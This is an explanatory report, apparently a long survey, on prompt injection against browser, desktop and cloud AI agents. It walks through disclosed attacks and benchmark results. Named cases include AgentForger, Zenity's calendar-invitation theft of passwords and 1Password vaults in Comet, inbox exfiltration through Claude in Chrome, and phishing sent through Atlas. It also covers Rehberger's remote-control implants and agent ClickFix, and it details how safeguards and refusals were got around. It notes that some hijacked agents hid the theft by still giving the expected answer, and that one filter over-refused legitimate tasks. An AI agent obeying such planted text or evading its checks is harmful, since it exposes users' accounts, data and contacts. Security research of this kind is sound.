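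The 50 per cent figure has no stated number of trials or scoring rule. Five successes in ten attempts would be much weaker evidence than 500 in 1,000, and a single trial might have allowed several tries. Without these details, we can't estimate how many users were at risk or properly compare the result with other attack success rates.

It is also unclear how long the flaws were present. CAISI tested the released system, so paying users had access to a vulnerable version for at least a short time. OpenAI didn't say in its post whether anyone else found the flaws. The speed of the repair suggests that OpenAI changed ordinary software instead of retraining the model. If so, the repair broke this attack chain but may have left the agent almost as easy to hijack as before.

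### A shell on the temporary machine

The security company Aurascape found another way to control the agent's computer. On 4 August 2025, it reported to OpenAI that its researchers had obtained a reverse shell on the virtual machine behind ChatGPT's agent mode. In a reverse shell, the target machine opens a connection to the attacker's computer and accepts commands through it. Attackers use reverse shells because many networks block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. OpenAI confirmed the problem the same day and patched it within two weeks.

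Aurascape says the vulnerability affected only the short-lived machine assigned to one user's session and didn't expose ChatGPT customer data. Aurascape was mainly concerned that users could have bypassed the safeguards and misused the feature. In that case the attacker is the person who started the session, as in a jailbreak, and gains a computer with fewer restrictions than OpenAI intended. They might, for example, use it to attack other systems from OpenAI's network, but they wouldn't gain access to another person's email.

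CAISI's attack had a different victim, because it gave an outsider control of another person's session, including the websites where that person had logged in. Both attacks ended in remote control of a temporary machine, but the machine was probably the least valuable thing CAISI could reach. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the two attacks exploited any of the same flaws.

### An agent that takes orders by email

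By 2026 OpenAI also offered agents that continue working after the user has left. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that run in the cloud for organisations, follow a schedule, use connected apps and ask for approval when needed. Staff create them by telling a conversational builder what they want. In July 2026 the security company Zenity published AgentForger, an attack on this builder.

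The attack is a form of cross-site request forgery, an old method in which a hostile link or page makes a person's browser send a request they didn't intend to a website. The website accepts the request because the browser is already logged in. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* explains that a link to the builder's real web address could include an instruction. When the page opened, the builder immediately submitted the instruction as if the user had typed it and pressed enter, without waiting for them to check it.

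The victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to workspace agents and have already connected at least one app, such as Outlook or Slack. They also had to click the link, which Zenity disguised in an email as an offer of a useful template. The builder then did the rest:

1. It created an agent and attached the apps that the victim had previously authorised, so no new consent screen appeared.
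2. It changed the approval settings so that the agent could send email and take other actions without asking.
3. It published the agent and set up overlapping schedules that made it run every five minutes.
4. It started a preview, which used the victim's real accounts.

On each run, the agent checked the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the orders in them and emailed back the results, which made the inbox a command and control channel. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes tests in which the agent mapped the organisation's staff and projects, and found a board presentation about planned job cuts, a file with employees' pay and passwords in Slack. It also sent colleagues a Teams message in the victim's name, with a link to a fake login page.

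Better separation of instructions from data would not have prevented this, because the builder received the attacker's words in the place reserved for the user's. Even a model that always recognised the source of its input would have treated them as the user's. The new agent's own instructions then told it to obey the attacker's emails. A more cautious model might have refused to switch off every approval, but the basic errors were in the software, which ran an instruction from a link without confirmation and let it change the settings meant to protect the user.

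Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instruction. That stops this attack, but it wouldn't by itself prevent an instruction that arrived another way from changing the approval settings. Zenity, which sells protection for these agents, says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw outside its research.

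An AgentForger attacker didn't need to control a computer. The agent already had the victim's permissions, and it would have kept working until someone noticed and removed it, even if the victim closed the browser and never opened ChatGPT again. CAISI's attack gave control for one session, but ending that session wouldn't have recovered stolen files or recalled messages sent in the user's name. Aurascape's shell lasted only as long as its temporary machine. None of the three attacks gave the attacker control of the user's own desktop, which is the target in attacks on agents that run there. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's later browser, let the agent act inside the user's own browser.

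### CAISI's standards initiative

When CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, it was already asking companies, academics and security researchers how to build and deploy agents safely. The request, announced in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, notes that agents share some risks with other software, such as faulty authentication, but also present security challenges of their own. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent had shown how dangerous these two kinds of risk can be in combination.

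The clearest public result by June was a collection of responses containing proposals, not finished standards. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds repeated calls for basic shared tools. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, similar to the CVE list, which gives each known software flaw its own number. Such a database could help developers learn from attacks such as CAISI's, but only if companies published more than OpenAI did. Princeton researchers wanted reliability tests and argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9 to 99.999 per cent of the time.

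CAISI has also gained access to more models. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI announced agreements with more developers on 5 May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. These agreements cover testing and research, so they could lead to more findings like the one in ChatGPT Agent, but they don't set security requirements for products.

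In their responses to CAISI, Anthropic and Microsoft argued that US federal definitions of a security incident don't fit a case in which an authorised agent causes harm. AgentForger, which Zenity reported about three months later, is close to such a case. The victim had authorised every app the agent used, and OpenAI's software treated the agent as the victim's own.

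## Desktop agents led to install remote-control software

ChatGPT Agent works on a temporary machine that OpenAI hosts. Other computer-use agents run on a desktop that the customer provides, which may hold the customer's files and programs. In October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released a trial version of such an agent, a security researcher used a web page to make the agent install software that gave him control of the machine.

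### Screenshots and clicks

A computer-use agent runs in the same kind of loop as other agents, but its main input is screenshots. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point or a few keystrokes. The software performs the action, takes a new screenshot and queries the model again.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that sees only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. It can operate almost any program that a person can, including old office software with no other interface. Claude Computer Use, Anthropic's agent, could also run commands directly.

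Screenshots take up a lot of the prompt, so Qwen-CUA keeps at most 20 of them. Beyond that limit, the software replaces older screenshots with a fixed line of text, ten steps at a time, but keeps the model's reasoning and actions from those steps. This could help an attacker, because if the model has copied a planted instruction into its plan, the plan stays in the prompt after the screenshot showing where the instruction came from is removed.

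Any text on the screen can carry such an instruction, including a forum comment, a chat message, a pop-up or the words in a picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated Windows and macOS desktops to test this in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. In one of their Windows cases, text inside an image leads the agent to send the computer's saved Wi-Fi passwords to an outside server. An agent that sees only the screen will miss text hidden in a page's code, the kind that steered Bing Chat in 2023, so the attacker has to use text that a person could also read. The user may still not see it, because people use agents so that they don't have to watch the screen.

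The agent also has the same permissions as the user who is signed in. The operating system treats the agent's clicks and keystrokes as the user's, so the agent can open the user's documents, use programs that are already logged in and start other programs.

### A program from a web page

The researcher was Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red. He first used Sliver to set up a command-and-control server, from which an attacker sends orders to compromised machines. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable to worrying command prompt* describes Sliver as a legitimate security-testing tool that criminals often misuse. He also used Sliver to make a small program that connects any computer running it to the server. He then put the program online, along with a web page containing instructions for the agent.

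Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* recounts Rehberger's failed first attempts to get Claude to download the program from the command line. Claude objected to the untrusted address and to commands it considered dangerous. Rehberger then tried an approach that works on people, presenting the program as something useful with an ordinary link to click in the browser, and Claude clicked the link.

Claude didn't find the file in the folder where it first looked, so it searched the machine for it. It then changed the file's permissions so that the program could run, and started it. The program connected to the server, which let Rehberger run commands on Claude's machine. The page hadn't explained how to find the file or make it executable, so Claude worked out those steps itself, as it would have for a user who wanted the program.

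In *ZombAIs*, Willison (2024) called the attack "pretty much the simplest thing that can possibly work". The failed attempts are also informative, because Claude objected to only one of two routes to the same result, a stranger's program running on the machine. Its caution seems to have depended on whether particular commands and addresses looked suspicious, which fits Ye and colleagues' later finding that models rely on recognising known attacks. Rehberger added that Claude could write and compile malware itself, so blocking downloads wouldn't be enough.

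### Warnings and responses

Anthropic had warned customers about this risk. Its disclaimer, quoted by TechRadar, suggested precautions "to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions". When Rehberger reported his attack, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" because the disclaimer already covered the risk, according to *Agentic ProbLLMs*, his slides for a December 2025 talk (Rehberger, 2025). He concluded that customers and developers were on their own.

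The warning was accurate, and Anthropic had no quick fix for prompt injection. But an agent isolated from all sensitive data and actions can't do much of a person's work.

In 2025 Rehberger repeated the attack on OpenHands, an agent that writes software. He told it only to load a website. The page carried the text that had worked on Claude, and he changed only the program. OpenHands downloaded and ran the program, and the machine connected to his server. Rehberger notes that planted instructions often work across agents, so an attacker doesn't need to know which agent will visit a page.

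All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, was slow to respond. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, Rehberger reported the attack on 13 March 2025, got an acknowledgement on 30 March after a second reminder, received no reply to a further inquiry in June, and published in August. The company's setup guide told people to run the local version in a sandbox. This protects the rest of the computer, but an attacker can still take any code, data or passwords inside the sandbox. Rehberger therefore also recommended a firewall that limits outgoing connections, and wanted OpenHands to ask the user before running commands.

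### A fraud adapted for agents

ClickFix is a fraud that tricks people into installing malware themselves, so the attacker doesn't need a software flaw. Microsoft (2025) describes how phishing emails, malicious advertisements and compromised websites lead the victim to a visual lure, typically a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human. When the victim clicks a button, the page copies a command to the clipboard and gives instructions for pasting and running it. The method was still in use in August 2026, when Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign that spread information-stealing programs to Mac users.

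Rehberger presented a version of ClickFix for agents in May 2025, and Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* demonstrates it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent opens a page with a fake verification check and clicks a button, which copies a command to the clipboard. The page then shows further steps, with a picture of the terminal icon. The agent finds that icon on the desktop, opens the terminal, pastes the command and runs it. It then returns to the page and confirms that it has finished, and the site continues as normal.

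The clipboard makes the attack harder to spot because the command isn't on the screen when the agent decides to follow the steps. An agent that relies on screenshots sees only a routine series of clicks until it pastes the command, so it can't judge the command beforehand.

Claude sometimes refused, probably because Anthropic had trained it to let the user solve CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The refusals almost disappeared after Rehberger changed some labels so that the page looked less like a CAPTCHA. A simpler version of the attack, in which Claude read the command on the page and typed it, also worked well. The clipboard version worked on OpenHands on the first try.

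Infosecurity Magazine's *"PromptFix" Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* describes a related attack, PromptFix, which the security company Guardio built. The attack puts the instructions in an invisible text box, so it presumably works only on agents that read a page's code as well as its appearance.

Attackers can also impersonate colleagues to make a malicious link seem credible. In a macOS case from Chen et al., the attacker posts the link in a public Slack channel, then sends a direct message in a colleague's name to back it up. The agent reads both messages, opens the link and downloads the attachment, and the malware runs on the user's machine.

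### Visible instructions on five sites

Rehberger's few demonstrations showed that these attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, the agent meets a visible malicious instruction while carrying out a harmless request from the user. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and in a message on the other two. More than half of the attacks try both to steal private information and to do something else without permission, such as deleting a file.

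Cao and colleagues tested six agents confined to a browser and two computer-use agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three language models judged from the record of each run whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. Their majority verdicts matched human labels 98 per cent of the time on attempts and 95 per cent on completion.

On the Booking.com copy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 12 per cent of the attacks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37 per cent (both models have since been superseded). The older model recognised the attack 64 per cent of the time, and the newer one only 17 per cent. On Messenger and email, both models completed between 37 and 51 per cent of the attacks.

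Attacks seem to work better when they resemble the user's task. Cao and colleagues found that an email agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro tried the malicious task 97 per cent of the time when its job was to reply to emails, but 17 per cent of the time when it only had to summarise them. A request to send a message stands out less when the agent is already writing and sending messages. By contrast, a pop-up about local files has little to do with summarising the day's news, and the two Claude models rarely followed one on the BBC copy.

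### From a forum comment to the user's files

Rehberger's attacks began on a web page and ended on the computer, so a test of such attacks needs both a website and a desktop. Earlier test desktops connected to the live web, where researchers can't safely plant attacks, and earlier test copies of websites didn't include a desktop. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combines a desktop with copies of websites. Its agents use a virtual Ubuntu computer whose browser opens private copies of a Reddit-like forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In this setup, an instruction in a forum comment can lead the agent to delete a file on the computer, and files from the computer can also end up in a public post.

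The benchmark has nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software with the help of a forum thread, and 24 attacks. Liao and colleagues paired each task with each attack and made four versions of each pair, with the user's request either vague or specific and the planted instructions in either plain language or code, for a total of 864 cases. The attacker can write only where any visitor could, and presents the harmful action as a necessary step in the task.

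For the main results, the agent starts on the page with the planted text. A script checks the computer and websites afterwards to determine whether the attack succeeded, and GPT-4o reads the record to judge whether the agent tried. Each case runs three times and counts as a success if any run succeeds.

| Agent | Tried the attacker's task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
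| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator, user rejects the attack when asked | 14.1% | 7.6% |

These agents are also obsolete. The gap between attempts and successes was widest for data theft, because the agent had to find a file, read it and then send its contents somewhere. On the forum, GPT-4o tried to do this in 88 per cent of cases, but neither it nor any other agent succeeded. Deletion attacks succeeded much more often because a single command was often enough.

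An agent that fails to complete an attack can still do damage. In VPI-Bench, some agents uploaded a private file but didn't take the attacker's next step of deleting it. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two common frameworks, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action before refusing it. In RedTeamCUA, planted instructions didn't stop agents from finishing the user's own task, so a successful attack may be hard to notice.

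### Competence and completed attacks

The failures in RedTeamCUA suggest that a more competent agent could be more dangerous, because it would carry out attacks that a weaker one would fail to complete. For example, UI-TARS, which Cao and colleagues tried but left out of their main results, fell for the attacks but was not capable enough to complete them.

To test the claim, it helps to split the chance of harm into three parts:

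P(harm) = P(reach) · P(try | reach) · P(finish | try)

For the attack to succeed, the agent has to reach the planted text, attempt the attacker's task after seeing it, and complete that task. A more capable agent should be more likely to reach the text and to complete the task. Training against prompt injection should make the agent less likely to attempt it.

Liao and colleagues ran 50 of their cases from the beginning, so the agent had to find the page itself. They sorted the outcomes by hand, and dividing their counts gives an estimate of each probability.

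| Agent | Reached the text | Tried, if it reached | Finished, if it tried | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 78% | 59% | 91% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The table omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an attack success rate of 60 per cent, because ten of its runs ended abruptly and don't fit any of the steps.

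Opus 4.5 was about as likely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to try the attack once it had seen the text, but attacks on it succeeded far more often because it nearly always found the page and completed the attack. Opus 4.6 was better still at both, but it recognised the attack in half of the cases, so the success rate fell back to 50 per cent. With the same ability to recognise attacks and no other improvement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had a success rate of about 27 per cent, so the same level of resistance gives a more capable agent less protection.

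These estimates are rough because each rests on at most 50 cases. Liao and colleagues also chose the cases in which attacks had worked best on earlier agents, so the overall success rates are higher than they would be for a typical attack.

VPI-Bench supports the claim less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more attacks than its predecessor on the Booking.com copy because it followed planted instructions more often, but it finished a slightly smaller share of the attacks it tried, 62 per cent against 69. GPT-4o often couldn't find the right page in early trials, yet it completed more attacks than any other agent when Liao and colleagues placed it there. Competence matters once an agent has accepted the attacker's task, but models can easily differ more in how often they accept the task than in how well they carry it out.

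More reasoning doesn't clearly make prompt injection worse either. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots. As GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort went from low to high, the overall attack success rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent. But the rate for indirect prompt injection stayed between 82 and 91 per cent across all models and settings tested, so most of the rise must have come from other attacks, such as harmful requests by the user.

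A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is bad at carrying out tasks. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) compared Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build on attacks against web software. When an attack succeeded with one agent but failed with another, it failed because the agent made an execution error, and similar errors also broke legitimate tasks. Such failures were few, but they show why an attack success rate means little without the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks.

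### The newest desktop agents

Some recent agents are both more competent and harder to hijack. *Qwen-CUA* reports that its agent scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 73.3 for the general model Qwen3.7. On RedTeamCUA, attacks succeeded against the agent 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Qwen3.7. The agent's better resistance more than offset any added danger from its greater competence, at least against the benchmark's fixed attacks.

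*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 50 RedTeamCUA cases. The benchmark's own planted text succeeded 4 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and never against Gemini 3.5 Flash. With up to ten attempts per case, each informed by earlier failures, the rates rose to 24 and 28 per cent respectively. The same method reached 54 per cent against Opus 4.6, so the newer Claude model resisted better. The paper counted an attack as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, which leaves out attacks that did their damage but disrupted that task.

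In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a still newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 24 forum cases from RedTeamCUA. With up to three attempts per case, their adaptive attack succeeded in four of the 24 cases (16.7 per cent), compared with 66.7 per cent against Qwen3.5-Plus.

Part of Sonnet 5.5's advantage came from a filter that checks each new screenshot for prompt injection and returns a refusal if it finds something suspicious. The filter also interrupted legitimate work. Sonnet 5.5 completed only 41.7 per cent of the users' tasks, and none when the planted instructions were blatant. An attacker who can't take over such an agent may still be able to stop it from working by posting text that looks like an attack.

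## Browser agents and logged-in accounts

Many people stay logged in to their email, online shops and employer's systems in one browser. An agent that works inside that browser can use all these accounts without knowing their passwords. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, are complete browsers with built-in agents. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is an extension for an existing browser. In 2026 researchers published hijacks of all three that began with ordinary content: a calendar invitation, an email and a comment on X.

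### Why browsers keep sites apart

When a user logs in, the website stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser to identify the user. The browser sends the cookie back with later requests to that site. Without further protection, a malicious page could request the user's bank statement, and the browser would attach the bank's cookie and give the page the statement.

The same-origin policy prevents this. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address. A script from one origin can't read another origin's pages or stored data unless the other site allows it. The policy also supports the usual defence against cross-site request forgery, the method behind AgentForger. A website puts a secret token in its forms and rejects requests that lack it. Other sites can make the browser send a request, but the policy stops them from reading the token.

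The same-origin policy and anti-CSRF tokens don't stop a browser agent. The policy restricts scripts, but the agent reads and clicks as the user would, so it can copy text from one site and type it into another. When it submits a form, it uses the site's own form, which already contains the token. An attacker who can't run a script on the bank's page may only need to write instructions that the agent will follow.

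Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. Their malicious page contained a frame showing a page from another site. The browser displays both pages but doesn't let either read the other. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas read both, and the planted text led it to enter the summary in a form that automatically sent it to the attacker. The attack works only if the framed site permits framing and uses a loose cookie setting. A malicious advertisement in a frame can also steal from the page around it.

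The agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also had enough access to carry out such an attack if a prompt injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security at the time because their agents could do less. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection misses much of the point, because the study was about what would still protect the user after a successful injection, which was very little in the more powerful browsers.

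Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would record every origin the agent had read from in a session. An agent that had read nothing could send requests anywhere, one that had read from a single origin could send them only to that origin, and one that had read from several could send none. This would stop many thefts, but it would also block many useful tasks, such as finding a restaurant on one site and booking a table on another.

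The proposed rule would also miss some attacks within a single site, where the attacker's message and the user's private data have the same origin. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent looked up the user's contacts or messages and leaked them. If the agent can write on Instagram, it can send the data back through Instagram's own chat.

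### A calendar invitation in Comet

Zenity (2026) disclosed a family of attacks on browser agents on 3 March and named it PleaseFix, after the ClickFix fraud. The attacks on Comet are called PerplexedBrowser. One of them used the browser's ability to display files stored on the user's computer. An ordinary browser does this only when the user asks, but Comet's agent could also do so on its own as a step in a task.

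Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet in which the attacker sends the user a calendar invitation. The invitation starts with plausible meeting details. After many blank lines, it contains text that imitates a button, written in the format Comet uses to represent buttons to its model. More text imitates the reminders that Comet's software gives the agent, in a format Zenity knew from extracting the system prompt. The fake reminder says that the normal button for accepting the meeting is broken.

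The user asks Comet to accept the meeting. The agent follows the imitation button to the attacker's website, where instructions describe the remaining steps as a treasure hunt. It searches the user's folders, opens a file containing passwords and puts the contents into a web address. When it opens that address, the attacker's server records them. Zenity used dummy passwords, but the agent could have read real ones the same way.

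Zenity calls the attack "zero-click". The user has to ask Comet to handle the invitation, but doesn't have to click or approve anything afterwards. In one version, Comet gave a warning after sending the data. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* reports that the agent still returned the answer the user expected.

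Zenity Labs calls the underlying failure "intent collision", in which the agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Zenity Labs refined the invitation by sending versions from one test account to another until the attack worked reliably with many ordinary requests. A real attacker could do the same in private and then send the victim only the finished version. Zenity Labs gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attack was.

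### An unlocked password manager

The other path led to 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. To sign in to 1Password on a new device, a person needs both the account password and a long Secret Key. This is a strong defence against outsiders, but the agent was already running in the user's browser. In Zenity's tests, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to the user's online vault.

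Another calendar invitation led Comet to the 1Password vault, where it searched for a login, revealed the password and sent it to the attacker. Zenity Labs then extended the attack to the whole account. The agent opened the account settings, let the extension fill in the current password and set a new one. It then collected the Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers after a password change. As before, the user only had to ask Comet to handle the meeting. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a further proof of identity, would have stopped the attacker from logging in with the new password, but it wouldn't have kept the agent from reading passwords in the unlocked vault.

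Hall and Sen (2026), responding for 1Password in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, treat this as a risk of AI browsing in general and say that the attack doesn't bypass the product's security controls. They note that the extension fills in a password only on the site it belongs to. That is a good defence against fake login pages, but Comet could read the password in the vault and carry it to the attacker's site without autofill. 1Password added a setting to turn off automatic sign-in. For Claude, it now also offers a design in which the agent can see which logins the user has approved but never the passwords.

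### What Perplexity fixed

Zenity reported the file theft on 22 October 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and changed the browser's code to stop the agent, but not the user, from opening local files. This block did not depend on the model refusing a planted instruction. In January 2026, Zenity bypassed it by writing the file address in a different form. Perplexity fixed that too, and Zenity confirmed the fix on 13 February, before the public disclosure.

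Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes a later bypass of the block that used another variation of the address, which shows that even a rule in code has to cover every way of reaching what it protects. Zenity says it reported the bypasses to Perplexity, but does not say whether Perplexity has fixed the later one.

Perplexity did less about the password manager. It improved its detection of this kind of injection, made the agent ask for confirmation more often and let users bar the agent from chosen sites. Barring it from 1Password would have stopped the attack, but users have to set this up themselves. 1Password's automatic sign-in also remained on by default. Perplexity had blocked access to local files, but the agent could still mistake an invitation's text for part of the user's request. Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, calls this "an inherent vulnerability in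 agentic systems". Help Net Security's statement that Perplexity "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue" before disclosure therefore overstates the fix.

### An email read by Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome has a tool that runs JavaScript inside whatever page is open. The browser treats a script that Claude runs in Gmail as Gmail's own, so the same-origin policy doesn't stop the script from accessing the user's mail.

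Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that starts with a friendly email about coffee. The email also contained hidden text, fake conversation turns and instructions in an image. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude read the instructions and ran a short script. Claude refused scripts that looked dangerous, so Zenity had it load a package from an outside server. The package generated an identification number, which was its apparent purpose, but it also copied the inbox and sent it to the attacker, and the user still received the summary.

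Access to the inbox also made it possible to take over other accounts, because many services email a code to the account holder when someone tries to log in or reset a password. Zenity's script waited for these codes and forwarded them to the researchers, who used them to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude's website. For Slack, they had a second copy of Claude on their server request the code. Another version of the attack shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, who would keep access even if the user changed their password.

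Claude's cautious mode, "ask before acting", didn't stop the initial script, because the JavaScript tool could run without approval for the site. In the Drive attack, the planted text led Claude to include Google Drive in its proposed plan, and in that mode the user had to accept a plan to read emails and help with Drive. A user who had asked only for a summary might have noticed the addition, but could easily have missed it.

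Zenity reported the initial attack on 27 December 2025. A month later the report was closed as "Informative", the same label Rehberger received in 2024. HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed the account-takeover report as a duplicate, and Anthropic said it was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity says the vulnerabilities remained when it published the details, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes them as unpatched.

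In version 1.0.41 of its browser extension, Anthropic did fix a flaw that looked more like an ordinary software error. TechRadar's *No clicks, no permission prompts. Just visit a page, and an attacker* reports that Koi Security found that a web page could control the extension through a vulnerable part of Anthropic's website. The user only had to visit the page.

In July 2026 Manifold Security reported a weakness in how the extension starts nine built-in tasks. The extension waits for a click but doesn't check that a person made it (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Another extension can fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The user must already have installed the hostile extension, so this attack is harder to carry out than one using a malicious email. If the user has also chosen "Act without asking", Claude reads the data silently.

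### Anthropic's published success rates

Before offering the extension to the public, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios for the August 2025 preview. Safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6 per cent to 11.2 per cent, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. For attacks designed for browsers, such as instructions in hidden form fields, they reduced it from 35.7 per cent to zero.

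The two overall rates apply to autonomous mode, in which Claude acts without asking. Anthropic didn't recommend using that mode. Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate", and it seems far too high for an agent that reads email from strangers every day.

When Anthropic released the extension more widely, it changed the test to use an adaptive attacker, which tries and combines many techniques already known to work. It tested four models, each on its own, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. The lowest published success rate is for Claude Opus 4.8, though newer models have since been released. Anthropic reports that this rate is below 0.08 per cent with current safeguards, in internal tests that combine known techniques.

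The fall from 11.2 to 0.08 per cent suggests a large improvement, but the model, the safeguards and the attacks all changed, so the two numbers don't measure its size. The newer figure is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle a technique that isn't yet in Anthropic's collection. Even a low rate can matter when an attacker can easily send many attacks. If the 0.08 per cent rate applied to each email, an attacker who emailed 100,000 users of the extension could hijack up to 80 of their agents.

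### OpenAI's automated attacker

At the launch of Atlas in October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem", Futurism reports. Atlas had a logged-out mode for tasks that don't need the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode meant to keep users attentive on sensitive sites, according to Fortune (2025).

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that OpenAI had trained to attack the Atlas agent, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. The model writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of what the agent would think and do. The model uses the record to revise the instruction, and repeats this several times before settling on an attack. OpenAI expects its attacker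 to have an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

In one example, the model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI used attacks like this to strengthen the safeguards around the agent and to train a new version of it, which it released to all Atlas users. Some of the attack strategies hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

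OpenAI gives no success rates before or after the update, so we can't tell how much it helped. In the same post, OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely to be fully solved, compares it to online scams, and says that firm guarantees are difficult. It aims to find attacks before criminals do and make them harder to carry out.

### A comment on X

Zenity Labs reported two hijacks of Atlas in *Grand Theft Atlas* on 11 January 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's post. Zenity doesn't say whether it attacked the updated agent. It called Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it had tested, because Atlas couldn't open local files and had several filters and confirmation steps.

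Both attacks began with a comment under a popular post on X. In the first, the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment led the agent to Zenity's website. According to the website, the agent had to complete some tasks in a test copy of WhatsApp to finish signing up, but the "test copy" was the user's real account. Atlas read the contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it.

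Several safeguards failed. One classifier checked only the part of the page on the screen, so Zenity spread its instructions over a long page. A filter for prompt injection worked much less well in Hebrew than in English. OpenAI had also told the agent to get confirmation before sending a message, but this rule was in the system prompt, and Zenity claimed in the planted text that the user had already agreed. The false claim of human review had worked against Anthropic's classifiers in much the same way.

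In the other attack, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but stopped at the final purchase button. OpenAI had blocked this step in code, and Zenity couldn't get past the block after days of trying. Zenity instead had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which the block didn't cover. Rufus treated the request as the customer's and bought the goods.

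Neither attack needed the user to click or approve anything after the first request. Atlas's status ribbon turned red, as it does on sensitive sites, but the user would have noticed only by watching the agent work. OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks" on 17 February and said it was still working on resistance to such attacks. Zenity reports no patch and says there is no single fault to fix, because the agent is designed to read content and act on it.

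### From a browser tab to local programs

Zenity presented a wider set of attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026). The attacks targeted five products, including Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. One method needs a single click, by the user or the agent, to plant false entries in the browser's history. The agent later treats these entries as facts about the user, much as it would a poisoned memory. With this method, the agent on Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository.

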